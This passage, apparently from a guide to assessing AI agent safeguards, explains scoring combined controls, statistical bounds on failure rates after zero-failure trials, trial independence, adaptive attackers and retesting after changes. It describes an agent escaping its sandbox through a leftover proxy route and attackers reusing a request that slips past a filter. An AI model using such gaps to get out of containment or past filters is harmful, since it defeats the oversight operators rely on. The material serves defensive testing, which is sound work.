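Suppose the example agent's operator adds a strict firewall that scores 3 but leaves an old route open through a proxy that scores 1. The highest-score rule gives the combined setup a 3, but the agent can use the proxy, so the effective score is 1. An assessor can find this by enabling both products as the operator will use them and trying every route out of the sandbox. The taxonomy recommends running its test program in the combined environment too.

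### What 300 trials without a failure show

Some controls give different results on different attempts. A filter that uses a language model to recognise harmful requests may block one and miss a similar one. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". An assessor can estimate from the number of trials how high that rate might be.

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

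(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which gives 1%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The bound means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. A rate of 1% per session could still matter, since an agent with 1,000 sessions a year would have about ten failures.

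A result of zero sandbox escapes can't be interpreted without the number of trials. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its intended sandbox. If that result came from 10 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate would be 26%. With 3,000 trials, it would be 0.1%.

Repeated trials also have to be independent. A firewall with fixed rules gives the same result every time, so 300 identical attempts provide little more evidence than one. If an assessor runs 30 different scenarios ten times each, and each scenario's repetitions all end the same way, she has only 30 independent results. The bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would give.

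The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because it describes the average over the kinds of trial the assessor ran. Suppose one in 1,000 possible requests gets past a filter every time. An assessor who tries 300 requests at random has a 74% chance of finding no failure, but an attacker who finds a request that works can use it repeatedly.

Testers can find much less harm in random trials than in adversarial tests. If the sessions in Wang and colleagues' first trial of tool-call checks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 5%. After adapting the scenarios to the checks, they found a rate of 28%. An assessor should therefore report random trials and adversarial tests separately, and say how long the testers had and what they knew about the system.

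The bound also doesn't apply to a changed configuration. If the example agent passes 300 trials and its operator then replaces the model behind a filter, the new version starts with no trials. After 30 passes, its bound is 9.5%. Adding the earlier results would lower the bound to 0.9%, but that assumes the change made no difference, which is what the new trials are meant to test. The operator can reasonably keep the old results after a change that clearly can't affect the control, such as a new label in the log viewer. A new model, sandbox image or network rule calls for another test.
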